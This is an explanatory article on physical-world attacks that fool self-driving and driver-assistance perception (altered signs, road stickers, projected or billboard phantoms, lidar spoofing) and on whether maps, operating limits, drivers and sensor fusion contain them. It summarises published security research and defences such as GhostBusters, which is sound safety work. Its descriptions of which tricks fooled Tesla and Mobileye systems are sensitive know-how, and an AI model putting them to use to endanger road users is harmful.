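# How maps, operating limits and human oversight contain attacks on vehicle perception

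## From a false perception to a crash: the parts of the system in between

A perception attack deliberately changes what a vehicle's sensors detect, causing its software to misread the scene. The change is usually made outside the car, with stickers on a road sign, a printed poster, a projected image or false paint on the road. Researchers have fooled production cars this way, including cars with systems from Tesla and Mobileye, which supplies driving cameras to many carmakers. Most of this research concerns the software that interprets camera images. Whether a misread sign leads to a collision also depends on stored maps, limits on where the vehicle may drive, remote staff and the person in the driver's seat. Here, a buffer is any part of the deployed system, other than the attacked perception model, that can keep a false perception from causing harm.

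Attacks on signs cause different kinds of perception errors. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign or object. For example, stickers on a stop sign can keep the camera software from detecting it, even though people can still read it. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that does not exist, such as a stop sign where there is only a roadside poster. The false object may also be a phantom, a projected or displayed image with no depth that the vehicle treats as real. An alteration attack makes the system detect a real sign but misread it, for example by reading a 25 mph limit as 75 mph.

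Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list missed signs, speeding and unexpected emergency braking among the possible results of these attacks. They also found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

### One altered sign, from camera to wheels

Suppose a car approaches the 25 mph sign that registers as 75. Wang and colleagues used 25 mph signs in their own tests partly because such signs usually stand in residential or school districts, where children may be crossing. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides a self-driving system into sensing, perception and decision layers, with a cloud service that supplies maps and software updates. The false reading of 75 has to pass through each layer uncorrected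 before it can make the car drive too fast.

**Sensing.** The car carries cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, satellite positioning and often lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light. These sensors overlap in detecting solid objects, so lidar can show that a pedestrian detected by a camera is only a flat picture. They overlap much less in reading a printed number. In the designs that Deng and colleagues describe, cameras recognise signs, while lidar and radar measure distances. An altered sign is still a metal plate on a post, so the distance readings will, if anything, support the camera's detection of a sign.

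**Detection.** A neural network takes each camera frame and outputs the position and type of every sign it finds, usually with a confidence score. The error begins at this stage. A high score means that the image closely matches a pattern the network learned in training, and an effective attack produces such a match.

**Tracking.** Software then links detections from one frame to the next, so that a single odd frame does not count as a new sign. An alteration that works only from one distance or angle may fail here. Wang and colleagues report that tracking typically holds a result for under three seconds. But many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

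**Comparison with a map.** A high-definition (HD) map is a detailed record of lanes, signs, signals and kerbs that companies build in advance with lidar and other sensors. The car works out its position from satellite positioning, motion sensors, lidar and the map, then compares what the map shows at that spot with what it senses. The expectation the map provides is called the map prior. If the map lists a speed limit of 25 and the camera reports 75, the car follows a rule that engineers wrote beforehand, such as taking the lower number, using the newer one, slowing down or asking for help. This check could stop the error without human involvement. A car with an ordinary navigation map that includes speed limits can make a cruder version of it.

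**Planning.** The decision layer predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path and a speed. The speed limit only caps that speed. A car behind a slow van stays behind it even if the car misreads a sign as showing a higher limit, and a system designed for a top speed of 45 mph will not attempt 75 mph. The planner may therefore reduce the effect of the error without detecting it.

**Control.** The last stage turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Harm is still not immediate. At a gentle acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about four and a half seconds and 70 metres to go from 25 to 45 mph. A driver who notices has roughly that long to press the brake. A remote helper has the same time, but only if something has alerted them to the car. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts later still, braking without the driver when it predicts a collision.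 It can respond to a child in the road, but it doesn't prevent the car from arriving too fast.

Some cars do not have these separate stages. Deng and colleagues describe end-to-end models, in which one network takes in camera images and outputs a steering angle and a speed. Such a network may never produce an explicit reading of the sign that could be checked against a map. Its engineers would have to check the output instead, for instance by using the map to cap the speed.

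### Who is responsible for catching the error

Which human, if any, backs up the software depends on the kind of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the six commonly used levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). For perception attacks, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3.

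At Level 2, a driver-assistance system handles both steering and speed while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. The ISO/SAE edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Level 3 still relies on a person who must be ready to take over when the system requests it. Robotaxis are Level 4 systems, which do not rely on a person to take over.

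Under the standard, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same model of car can be a Level 2 vehicle in one city and run without a driver in another. The levels describe roles, not how well they are performed. In SAE International's example, a driver who fails to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Calling a car Level 2 therefore means that its design assigns a human to correct a misread sign. How often the human does so has to be measured separately.

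AEB and lane-keeping assistance fall outside the levels because they intervene only momentarily and leave the driver's role unchanged. The simplest vehicle considered here only recognises signs and shows them on the dashboard, so it too automates none of the driving. If it wrongly displays a speed limit of 75, this does harm only if the driver believes it.

### Limits, helpers and the safe stop

A robotaxi has no driver to fall back on, so its operator relies on other safeguards. The broadest is the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. ACT Research's *what is operational design domain* quotes SAE's definition, which covers any specific conditions for which a system or feature was built. Supervised systems also have ODDs, but a carmaker may rely on the driver to stay within them.

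A geofence is a software boundary that keeps a vehicle inside a defined area or off certain roads, and it enforces one part of the ODD. ISO/SAE's example of a Level 4 feature does all the driving within a geofenced urban centre. Operators move the boundary as their business grows. In October 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

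In remote assistance, a distant human gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, such as an answer to a question or a suggested course, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. The 2021 revision of the SAE standard treats this as a separate function from remote driving, as Autonomous Vehicle International noted at the time.

The last part is the minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state that a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue safely. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition, ties this response to two triggers: a system failure that affects the driving task, or departure from the ODD. A successful perception attack may trigger neither, because the camera still works, the network returns a high-confidence output, and the car remains within its ODD. Unless another part of the system detects a conflict, nothing prompts the vehicle to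 stop or call anyone.

The table shows where each kind of vehicle could catch a false perception. Designs vary within each column, especially in their use of maps.

| Buffer | Car with sign recognition only | Level 2 car | Geofenced robotaxi (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Sometimes, with speed limits only | Sometimes, in varying detail | Often an HD map |
| Limit on where it operates | None | Some systems work only on certain roads | Geofence and wider ODD |
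| Person in the driver's seat | Does all the driving | Supervises and must correct errors | None |
| Remote assistance | None | None, as a rule | Yes |
| Collision avoidance | Often AEB | Usually AEB | Part of the driving system |
| Response when the system cannot continue | Driver carries on | Driver takes over | Vehicle seeks a minimal risk condition |

### Tesla and Waymo in late 2026

Tesla now operates both driver-assistance and automated systems. In its Level 2 product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver is the main buffer between a false perception and a crash. The product had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year before, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Tesla reported 1.48 million for the previous quarter.

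Tesla's driverless service is far smaller than its supervised one. By the end of September its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver, while supervised Teslas had driven more than 160 million in Europe alone since the first approval there. In Austin and Dallas the service includes the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees the car misread a sign cannot take over. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami as cities where Tesla uses its Model Y instead. In the San Francisco Bay Area the robotaxis still carry supervising drivers because of California's rules.

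Waymo's public service has no one in the driver's seat. It reached 14 cities in September, when the company opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet stood at about 4,000 vehicles in October, and Waymo plans to increase it to 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that volume, vehicles running the same software could pass an altered sign on a busy street many times before anyone removes it.

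### What a misreading can end in

For anyone on the road, an attack has one of three outcomes: no effect on the vehicle, a needless stop or slowdown, or a dangerous movement.

Attacks on vehicle perception often have no visible effect on the car's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method and vehicle on four commercial car models, and 28 showed no successful attack. In such cases, the camera software may have read the sign correctly, or it may have been fooled and a later part of the system discarded the error. Only the second would be evidence of a buffer, and a test that records just the car's final behaviour cannot show which occurred.

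Appearing attacks, such as a false stop sign on an open road, typically cause needless stops and slowdowns. Dangerous movements include driving through a hidden stop sign, speeding past a school or following false markings into another lane. An alteration attack can cause either problem, since a car that reads a speed limit of 25 as 75 will drive too fast and one that reads 65 as 25 will drive too slowly.

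A buffer may turn a dangerous movement into a needless stop, which can also cause harm. A robotaxi that halts in its lane because its map and camera conflict has avoided speeding, but it now blocks the road, perhaps in front of an ambulance. If the attacker only wanted to stop traffic, the attack has succeeded. On a fast road, the slowdown can also cause a crash. Suppose a car brakes hard from 65 to 25 mph, and the driver behind brakes equally hard but 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by the delay multiplied by the drop in speed, or about 27 metres. A driver following one second behind starts with only 29 metres, which leaves a gap of about 2 metres.

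Human oversight can also replace a safe decision with a dangerous one. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Nobody had attacked the car, and no crash followed.

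## The case that the rest of the system contains the attack

When researchers publish an attack on a car's perception, the companies involved often point to a part of the system that the researchers did not attack. The driver can brake, the map may hold the correct speed limit, or another sensor may show that the road is empty. Tesla and Mobileye replied this way to three disclosures in 2019 and 2020, and those replies contain most of the case that the rest of the system keeps perception attacks from doing harm.

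### Stickers that led a Tesla into the opposing lane

Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had broken into Tesla's software before and reported the flaws to the carmaker. Its 2019 paper, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, presents three further results on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In one test, an image on a screen switched on the automatic wipers although the windscreen was dry. In another, the team broke into a Model S's computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. In the third, which required no access to the car, the team put small stickers on the road at an intersection, and Autopilot steered the car into the lane for oncoming traffic.

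The lane software resisted a hiding attack much better. Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to make a real lane line disappear from the camera's view, and succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The team suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and covered lines. Such training may have made the appearing attack easier, since the software detected a lane line with high confidence from a few small marks. The researchers also found that the car's steering decisions depended on camera-based lane recognition alone. They proposed that a car should recognise and ignore a lane that leads into oncoming traffic, which would have stopped the attack.

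Tesla said it had already fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad test with updates in 2017 and 2018, and that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. It mentioned no update in its answer about the stickers. In CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*, a Tesla spokesperson calls such altered surroundings "not a realistic concern", because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so.

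Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, took Tesla's side in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. He compared the stickers to a booby trap because someone had deliberately modified the road, and said it would be extremely difficult to set a limit for interventions of that sort. Tesla said the work did not qualify for an award under its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report software flaws. The company disputed the practical risk but not the quality of the research, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly praised, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk calls hackers findings of Tesla Autopilot flaws solid work*.

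### A 35 mph sign that the camera read as 85

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by the computer-security company McAfee, much of it on Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas. The researchers put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera read the limit as 85. With cruise control on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed.

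The car adopted the false limit only if the driver switched on cruise control in a certain way when the car encountered the altered sign, as Beene (2020) also reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. Even then, at a gentle acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car would have taken about 11 seconds and 300 metres to go from 35 to 85 mph, although it would have been 10 mph over the real limit after little more than two seconds.

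McAfee told Tesla about the problem in September 2019 and Mobileye in October. Both companies thanked the researchers, and neither announced plans to change the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled such cases. McAfee found no misreading in a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera, though it described that testing as very limited. The older version was still common among Teslas at the time.

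Mobileye's fullest public reply appears in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. The company said that the altered sign could also make a human driver read it as 85, and that the camera system was designed to support human drivers, not for autonomous driving. It said self-driving cars would not rely on sensing alone but would also use crowdsourced maps, which are compiled from data that many cars collect as they drive.

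Two parts of this reply conflict, because if the tape would fool a person, the driver may not correct the camera. A driver might still reject 85 as absurd for that street, but would need to know the road to do so. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it, but did not report which number they read.

### Signs that appear for a fraction of a second

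Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel attacked cars with phantom images, which they first projected and later showed on a screen standing in for a hacked digital billboard. Their first target was the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera with a small display that warns the driver but cannot steer or brake. When a drone projected a false sign onto a building, the speed limit on the display rose from 30 to 90 km/h. A projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough to fool the device, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*.

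Mobileye replied to that test in a conference call with Ars Technica. In the reporter's paraphrase, senior executives insisted that there was no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, and that the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. They reserved the word "spoofing" for inputs that a person would not recognise as an attack. They added that the same level of image recognition would be enough in semi-autonomous vehicles, where other inputs, such as GPS, would limit the effect of a false sign. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* later printed almost the same dismissal as a quotation passed on by the researchers, but the wording is so close to the reporter's paraphrase that it may not be Mobileye's own.

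The team then used a projector to test a Tesla Model X. According to the researchers' account, reproduced in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Paganini, 2020), a projected figure of a person made the car slow from 18 to 14 mph, and projected lane lines led it across the yellow line into the opposing lane. Tesla at first declined to comment because part of the research had used an experimental stop-sign feature and a modified vehicle configuration. The researchers left the stop-sign test out of their paper and said the modification had not influenced the braking or the lane change.

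By October 2020 they had results for the billboard version, this time on a car with Tesla's newest Autopilot computer. A stop sign that appeared for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one-eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye 630, according to a WIRED article that the university's cyber-security centre reposted, Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues report that Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of a campus road when a stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of a fast-food advertisement.

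This time Tesla gave a substantive answer, telling the researchers that Autopilot is for a "fully attentive driver" who keeps hold of the wheel and can take control whenever necessary. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way.

### The argument from supervision

Most of Tesla's replies, and Mobileye's remark that its camera supports human drivers, depend on the same reasoning:

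1. The attacked product is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it at all times.
2. A supervising driver will notice a wrong movement and correct it before it causes harm.
3. Therefore, a perception attack on such a car does not cause harm by itself.

Nobody in these exchanges disputes the driver's duty to supervise, but evidence could disprove the claim that drivers notice and correct the error in time. Tesla's wording makes that claim look better supported than it is by combining a fact about the controls (a driver can override) with a duty (a driver should be ready), neither of which shows how often drivers succeed.

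The tests offer some support for the view that a driver can contain an attack. McAfee's tester slowed the car without difficulty. When the Model X followed the projected lane lines, its owner braked and took control. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, treats this as what should happen with a Level 2 system. But the tester and the owner were taking part in experiments on the cars, so they had a reason to expect trouble that an ordinary driver would not have.

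The time available to react also varies greatly between attacks. A false speed limit takes effect over several seconds. A false lane can put the car in front of oncoming traffic almost at once. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 30 mph, close a gap of 100 metres in under four seconds. Sudden braking may be over before the driver understands it, and a driver who misses a half-second image on a billboard cannot explain what the car is doing.

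If people could be fooled too, as Mobileye claims, the driver would no longer be a safeguard. The claim is plausible for the taped sign but much less so for phantoms. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) drove a car with a Mobileye 630 towards projected signs at about 25 km/h on a closed road. The device accepted signs in colours that no real sign uses and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. Few drivers would obey a speed limit sign projected onto a tree. The result weakens Mobileye's comparison with human error, but it also helps Mobileye's case by suggesting that an attentive driver who sees the phantom could recognise the mistake.

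Phantoms that people overlook are harder to answer this way. Nassi and colleagues printed a lottery advertisement in which one winning number resembled a speed-limit sign, and attached it to the back of a car to imitate an advertisement on a bus. The Mobileye 630 in the following car displayed a limit of 30 km/h, though a person would have seen only a row of lottery numbers. This device only warns the driver, so the error could cause harm only if the driver believed the display.

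### The argument from maps and other sensors

The companies need a different argument for cars without a supervising driver. Mobileye gave one in its reply to McAfee. Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous-vehicle security architect at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave a version of it in response to the phantom research. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. A driverless car compares its camera's output with a stored map and with other kinds of sensor, such as lidar.
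2. An attack on the camera leaves the map and the other sensors correct.
3. When these sources disagree, the car chooses a safe action.
4. Therefore, fooling the camera is not enough to make a driverless car cause harm.

Lidar measures distance and velocity, so changing the picture on a billboard does not affect it. Miller therefore thought the phantom attacks would not have worked on most of the truly autonomous cars then in development. The Ben-Gurion team had not tested such cars.

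When a projected pedestrian appears on the road, the camera detects a person but lidar measures only flat road, which gives the software a good basis for discounting the person. A stop sign on a screen is harder to reject because real signs are also flat. Lidar would show a large rectangular panel where the camera detects a small octagon, and the software would have to reject the sign based on that difference in shape. Lidar can't help with McAfee's taped sign because the sign itself is real, so only a stored speed limit could contradict the number.

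Mobileye makes a mathematical case for separate sensors. It divides perception into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem, each able to detect critical objects without the other. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss an object is the probability that one misses it multiplied by the probability that the other does. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, the company has tested the idea with one fleet that used only cameras and another that used only radar and lidar. In the finished car, the camera subsystem is primary and the radar and lidar subsystem is the backup.

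Suppose the camera subsystem and the radar and lidar subsystem each miss one object in 10,000. Both would then miss the same object once in 100 million cases. If an attack always hid the object from the camera, the radar and lidar would still miss only one object in 10,000. The attack would make a miss 10,000 times more likely, but the car would still detect the object almost every time. This is a strong argument that the system can contain attacks that hide solid objects.

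Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the car responds whenever either subsystem detects an object. Under that rule, an appearing attack that fools only the camera will make the car brake for a phantom. If engineers required both subsystems to agree before the car brakes, the car would ignore the phantom, but it would also ignore a real object whenever either subsystem missed it. In this example, that happens about twice in 10,000 cases, or 20,000 times as often as under the first rule. Real systems can weigh how confident each sensor is, which reduces this tradeoff but doesn't remove it.

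Ben Nassi, who led much of the phantom research, made the same objection to Miller but gave no figures. Nassi said that a system that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents, so protection against phantoms "comes with a price". Miller answered that autonomous vehicles with lidar had solved the problem, and that the attack was not a serious one against the systems at Uber and Cruise. Miller had worked on both companies' vehicles, but the article gives no test results to support the claim.

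Evidence therefore bears most directly on the premise that the car acts safely when its sources conflict. The Model X shows that extra sensors do not guarantee this. It carried radar and ultrasonic sensors, and the phantoms had no depth for them to detect, but Nassi and colleagues report that the car still treated the phantoms as real. They believe that Tesla had probably chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the camera's detection of an obstacle is enough to make the car brake. The result does not refute Miller, because it concerns a supervised car without lidar. But it does mean that a list of a vehicle's sensors is weak evidence of protection unless the company also explains how the car resolves conflicts between them.

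Beene noted in 2020 that manufacturers were starting to add stored speed limits to their systems. A limit stored in a map could contradict a reading of 85, even in a supervised car. But a crowdsourced map may be less independent than it appears if the cars that supply its data use the same kind of camera and pass the same altered sign.

### Driverless fleets since 2020

In their post, McAfee's researchers called their work on the attack "highly academic at this time". Steve Povolny, the company's head of advanced threat research, thought attackers were quite unlikely to try it before truly autonomous vehicles existed, and hoped engineers would have dealt with these flaws by then.

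Waymo and Tesla now carry passengers in those vehicles every day, so Povolny's reason for expecting no attacks no longer holds, although this does not show that attacks have begun. The Ben-Gurion researchers argued that attacks are rare for a separate reason, which is that anyone who tampers with a car's surroundings usually risks being identified. They argued that drone-mounted projectors and hacked billboards reduce that risk, because the attacker can stay away from the scene and leaves no physical evidence there.

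The argument from human supervision no longer applies to these cars, so the argument from maps and other sensors matters more. In 2020, Mobileye forecast what self-driving cars would one day include. Researchers can now compare such forecasts with vehicles on public roads.

The argument that a supervising driver can contain an attack still matters for driver-assistance systems, which have also become more common. Tesla's view of altered surroundings appears to have changed little. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used footage from several cameras, including a Tesla's, to show that flashing emergency lights can make common object detectors lose track of a vehicle. They did not have access to Tesla's own detector. Tesla thanked them but said that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its bug bounty programme.

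One of McAfee's reassurances, in February 2020, was that the newest Teslas did not appear to recognise traffic signs at all, but by October the Ben-Gurion team had stopped one with a false stop sign.

Miller's lidar argument applies only to vehicles with lidar, such as Waymo's, which WIRED listed among them in 2020. Feldman and colleagues describe a shift among makers of semi-autonomous cars towards vision-based designs without radar or ultrasonic sensors. A driverless car built that way would have no driver to override the camera and no depth sensor to check it against.

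Such a car could still check the camera's detections with more software. The Ben-Gurion researchers built a model that examines an object's context, surface and reflected light to determine whether it is real. It scored 0.99 on a standard measure (the area under the curve), so it would rank a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real object 99% of the time. A later version combined several such models, each assessing a different property of the image, though Nassi conceded that it was not perfect.

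## The case that these layers are not a defence

Yisroel Mirsky replied to Tesla that people do not give the road their full attention while using Autopilot, and that the threat needs mitigating regardless of the warnings, according to the WIRED article that Cyber@BGU reposted. On this view, drivers, like any other component, will fail some of the time. A warning assigns responsibility, but it reduces danger only if it changes what drivers do. The attacker also does not need a typical driver to look away, because a false sign on a busy road reaches everyone who passes, including the few who are reading a message at that moment.

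Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised the US road-safety regulator, similarly warned in Fortune (2023) that drivers of automated cars become negligent and let the cars speed. Her warning is an expert's judgement and doesn't measure how often drivers miss an error.

Security researchers also consider the camera's mistakes more serious than minor bugs. In a statement carried by the news agency JNS, Ben Nassi called them "fundamental flaws in object detectors", which match visual features and have never learned to tell real objects from fake ones. If Nassi is right, a carmaker that corrects the response to one false sign will still face others, and the rest of the system must keep catching the errors.

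### Checks that fail together

Suppose a car meets 1,000 altered signs. Its sign detector misreads 100 of them, and a separate check, which is supposed to catch such errors, also fails on 100. The chance that an error gets past both is:

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(check fails when the detector has failed)

If the detector and the check each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of readings, so ten false readings in 1,000 get through. If the check instead uses the same camera image and fails 80% of the time when the detector does, both fail on 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, and 80 get through. The check then catches 20 of the detector's 100 errors instead of 90.

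The check fails on 100 signs out of 1,000 however much its failures overlap with the other part's, so testing the parts separately would not reveal the overlap. Measuring it requires testing both parts under the same attack.

The 80% is an illustration, but camera networks can overlap about that much. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors, but not most people, take for traffic signs. The researchers designed false stop signs to fool one detector, pasted them into real photographs in 1,000 variations, and ran seven other detectors on the results. The signs fooled those seven 42% to 100% of the time.

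In the same test, an older attack fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time, but it fooled six of the other seven detectors less than 7% of the time. A second camera network would have been a good check on the older attack but a poor one on DiffSign. A better attack can therefore make two checks less independent, even if the car stays the same.

Different kinds of sensor share fewer inputs, but only the camera can recognise a traffic sign, as *DARTS* (2018), an early paper on altered signs, points out. Some shared inputs are also hard to spot from outside the system. Tencent Keen Security Lab took apart Tesla's 2018 software and found that the steering controller located the car on a map, but that this map was built during the drive from the camera's lane detections. The map therefore could not have provided an independent check on a false lane detected by the camera. *SoK*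 (2025), a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes a similar link between GPS and lidar. Cars can use GPS to correct lidar measurements for their own movement, so false GPS signals can distort the lidar data too. Zhang, Luo and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical, since the attacker would need the victim's lidar readings.

### An opponent who chooses the place and moment

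Estimates based on chance faults average over all the places and times a car drives. If radar and lidar together miss one object in 10,000, a random camera error will almost never coincide with such a miss. An attacker, however, can look for what the missed objects have in common, perhaps a material or a viewing angle, and reproduce it. The one-in-10,000 figure doesn't measure how hard that weakness is to find.

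Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on vehicle positioning. Cars combine GPS with more reliable sensors, which normally outweigh a false GPS signal. The attacker waits until GPS can override those sensors before sending false signals. The attack caused off-road deviations despite the combination of sensors.

An attack can also leave the driver too little time to correct the car. *PHANTOM* (2025) simulates an illusion that takes shape only when the car is close to it. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the illusion fooled the detectors every time within a range of 7 to 8 metres. A car at 30 mph covers 8 metres in 0.6 seconds, so the driver could hardly react before reaching the illusion. Even under hard braking, the car needs about 11 metres to stop. The success rate comes from a driving simulator, and paint on a real road may work less well.

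A more ambitious attacker could deceive several sensors at once. In another survey, *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 papers and object to what they call a "false assumption" that sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is secure because it is redundant. They also criticise other researchers, who often demonstrate a flaw in one sensor and then recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack.

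Khan and colleagues inserted a false pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. Because both sensors agree, redundancy makes the false pedestrian more convincing. But the researchers edited the recordings directly. On a road, camera filters, distance and the precise timing that lidar requires would all make the false signals harder to produce, and the researchers do not claim that the attack would work there under all conditions.

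Researchers still know little about how often attacks defeat fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only four against fused sensors. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of 48 papers investigated attacks on fusion. The companies are partly responsible, because academics rarely have access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles.

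Zhang and colleagues do agree with the companies that fusion makes attacks on a single sensor considerably harder, and that a misread sign leads to a crash only in carefully designed scenarios. Attackers also lack perfect control. In *GhostImage* (2020), which uses light to create false patterns in a camera's image, the pattern must cover the target almost completely. But an attacker who fails on one car can often try again on the next.

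### The price of ignoring phantoms

The drawback Nassi had in mind is that a car built to ignore phantoms may also ignore a real pedestrian. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) allows a rough estimate of this risk. Its detector looks for ghost objects, which an attacker creates by sending false laser returns to a lidar. A solid object blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it, but a ghost usually does not. In tests with ghosts 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car, the shadow check caught 94% of them and wrongly flagged 6.9% of genuine cases.

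Attacks are so rare that, even at those rates, most flagged objects would be real. Among 100,000 objects of which ten were ghosts, the check would flag about nine ghosts and 6,900 real objects. A car that ignored every flagged object would be far more dangerous than one with no protection, and if it braked for them anyway, it would gain nothing from the check. Shadow-Catcher has a further stage that can correct some mistakes, so its final error rate should be lower. Still, any detector for rare attacks has to be extremely accurate on ordinary objects.

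Waiting to confirm an obstacle also delays braking for real ones. Cars already delay their reaction slightly so that dirt on a lens does not trigger the brakes. Moiseev (2021), in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, reports that at 60 km/h a car with the Mobileye device travels about 2 metres during this delay and the Tesla almost 7. A one-second delay would keep the car from reacting to a phantom shown on a billboard for half a second, but at that speed the car would travel 17 metres before it began to brake for a real child.

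Carmakers face this choice even without attackers. Fortune reported in 2023 that drivers had complained of Teslas on Autopilot stopping or changing speed for objects that did not exist. Making the system less sensitive would reduce those complaints but increase the risk of missing real objects. To reduce both kinds of error, the car has to get better at telling real objects from false ones, which is why the Ben-Gurion team wants to fix the perception system itself.

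### Repair inside perception

The team's own repair, GhostBusters, checks each road sign after the ordinary detector has found it. Four small neural networks examine different evidence:

- The context network looks at the surroundings with the sign masked out, to judge whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for texture that no sign would have, such as bricks or leaves.
- The light network looks for unusual brightness, since a projection gives off more light than a metal sign reflects.
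- The depth network uses movement between video frames to estimate the shape of the scene.

A fifth network combines their outputs into one decision. The researchers used separate networks because a single network tends to rely on the easiest clue, usually brightness, so an attacker would only have to disguise that.

*Phantom of the ADAS* reports that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real sign. Adding it to seven existing sign detectors cut the average success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to under 1%. GhostBusters took only 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, although Moiseev feared that running several checking networks would require "small clusters of supercomputers on wheels".

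The rate of zero false alarms calls for some caution because the researchers set the decision threshold to produce it, and the test set held 5,108 images, some of them phantoms. Even if every image had shown a real sign, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true error rate of about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 200 signs a day could discard a real one roughly every nine days.

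The team also tested eight attacks by an opponent with full knowledge of the networks. The committee was more accurate than any of its members alone, by more than 50% on average. This is a stronger test than most defences receive, although the designers ran it themselves.

GhostBusters may also miss printed images, because it was trained on street footage recorded at night and on signs projected onto nine surfaces. In daylight tests, production vehicles detected the DiffSign pictures as real signs in 97% of runs, while only 21% of the people surveyed thought they showed a real sign. A print gives off no light and has a clean surface, so two of GhostBusters' four networks would lose their main clues. The context network might still reject a print because of its location.

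Attackers have already adapted to other detectors. Some defences check for objects that change implausibly between frames. Zhang and colleagues describe a projector attack, SLAP, that evades these checks by switching on and off in short bursts.

Researchers are now building similar repairs for lidar. A mirror can make lidar report an object that is not there, although Charlie Miller is right that lidar ignores the picture on a billboard. *MirrorGuard* (2026) combines evidence about position, reflected intensity, timing and whether surfaces are solid. One test looks for laser returns that seem to come from behind a board that should have blocked the beam. A real object could not produce them, so the software treats them as evidence of a reflection.

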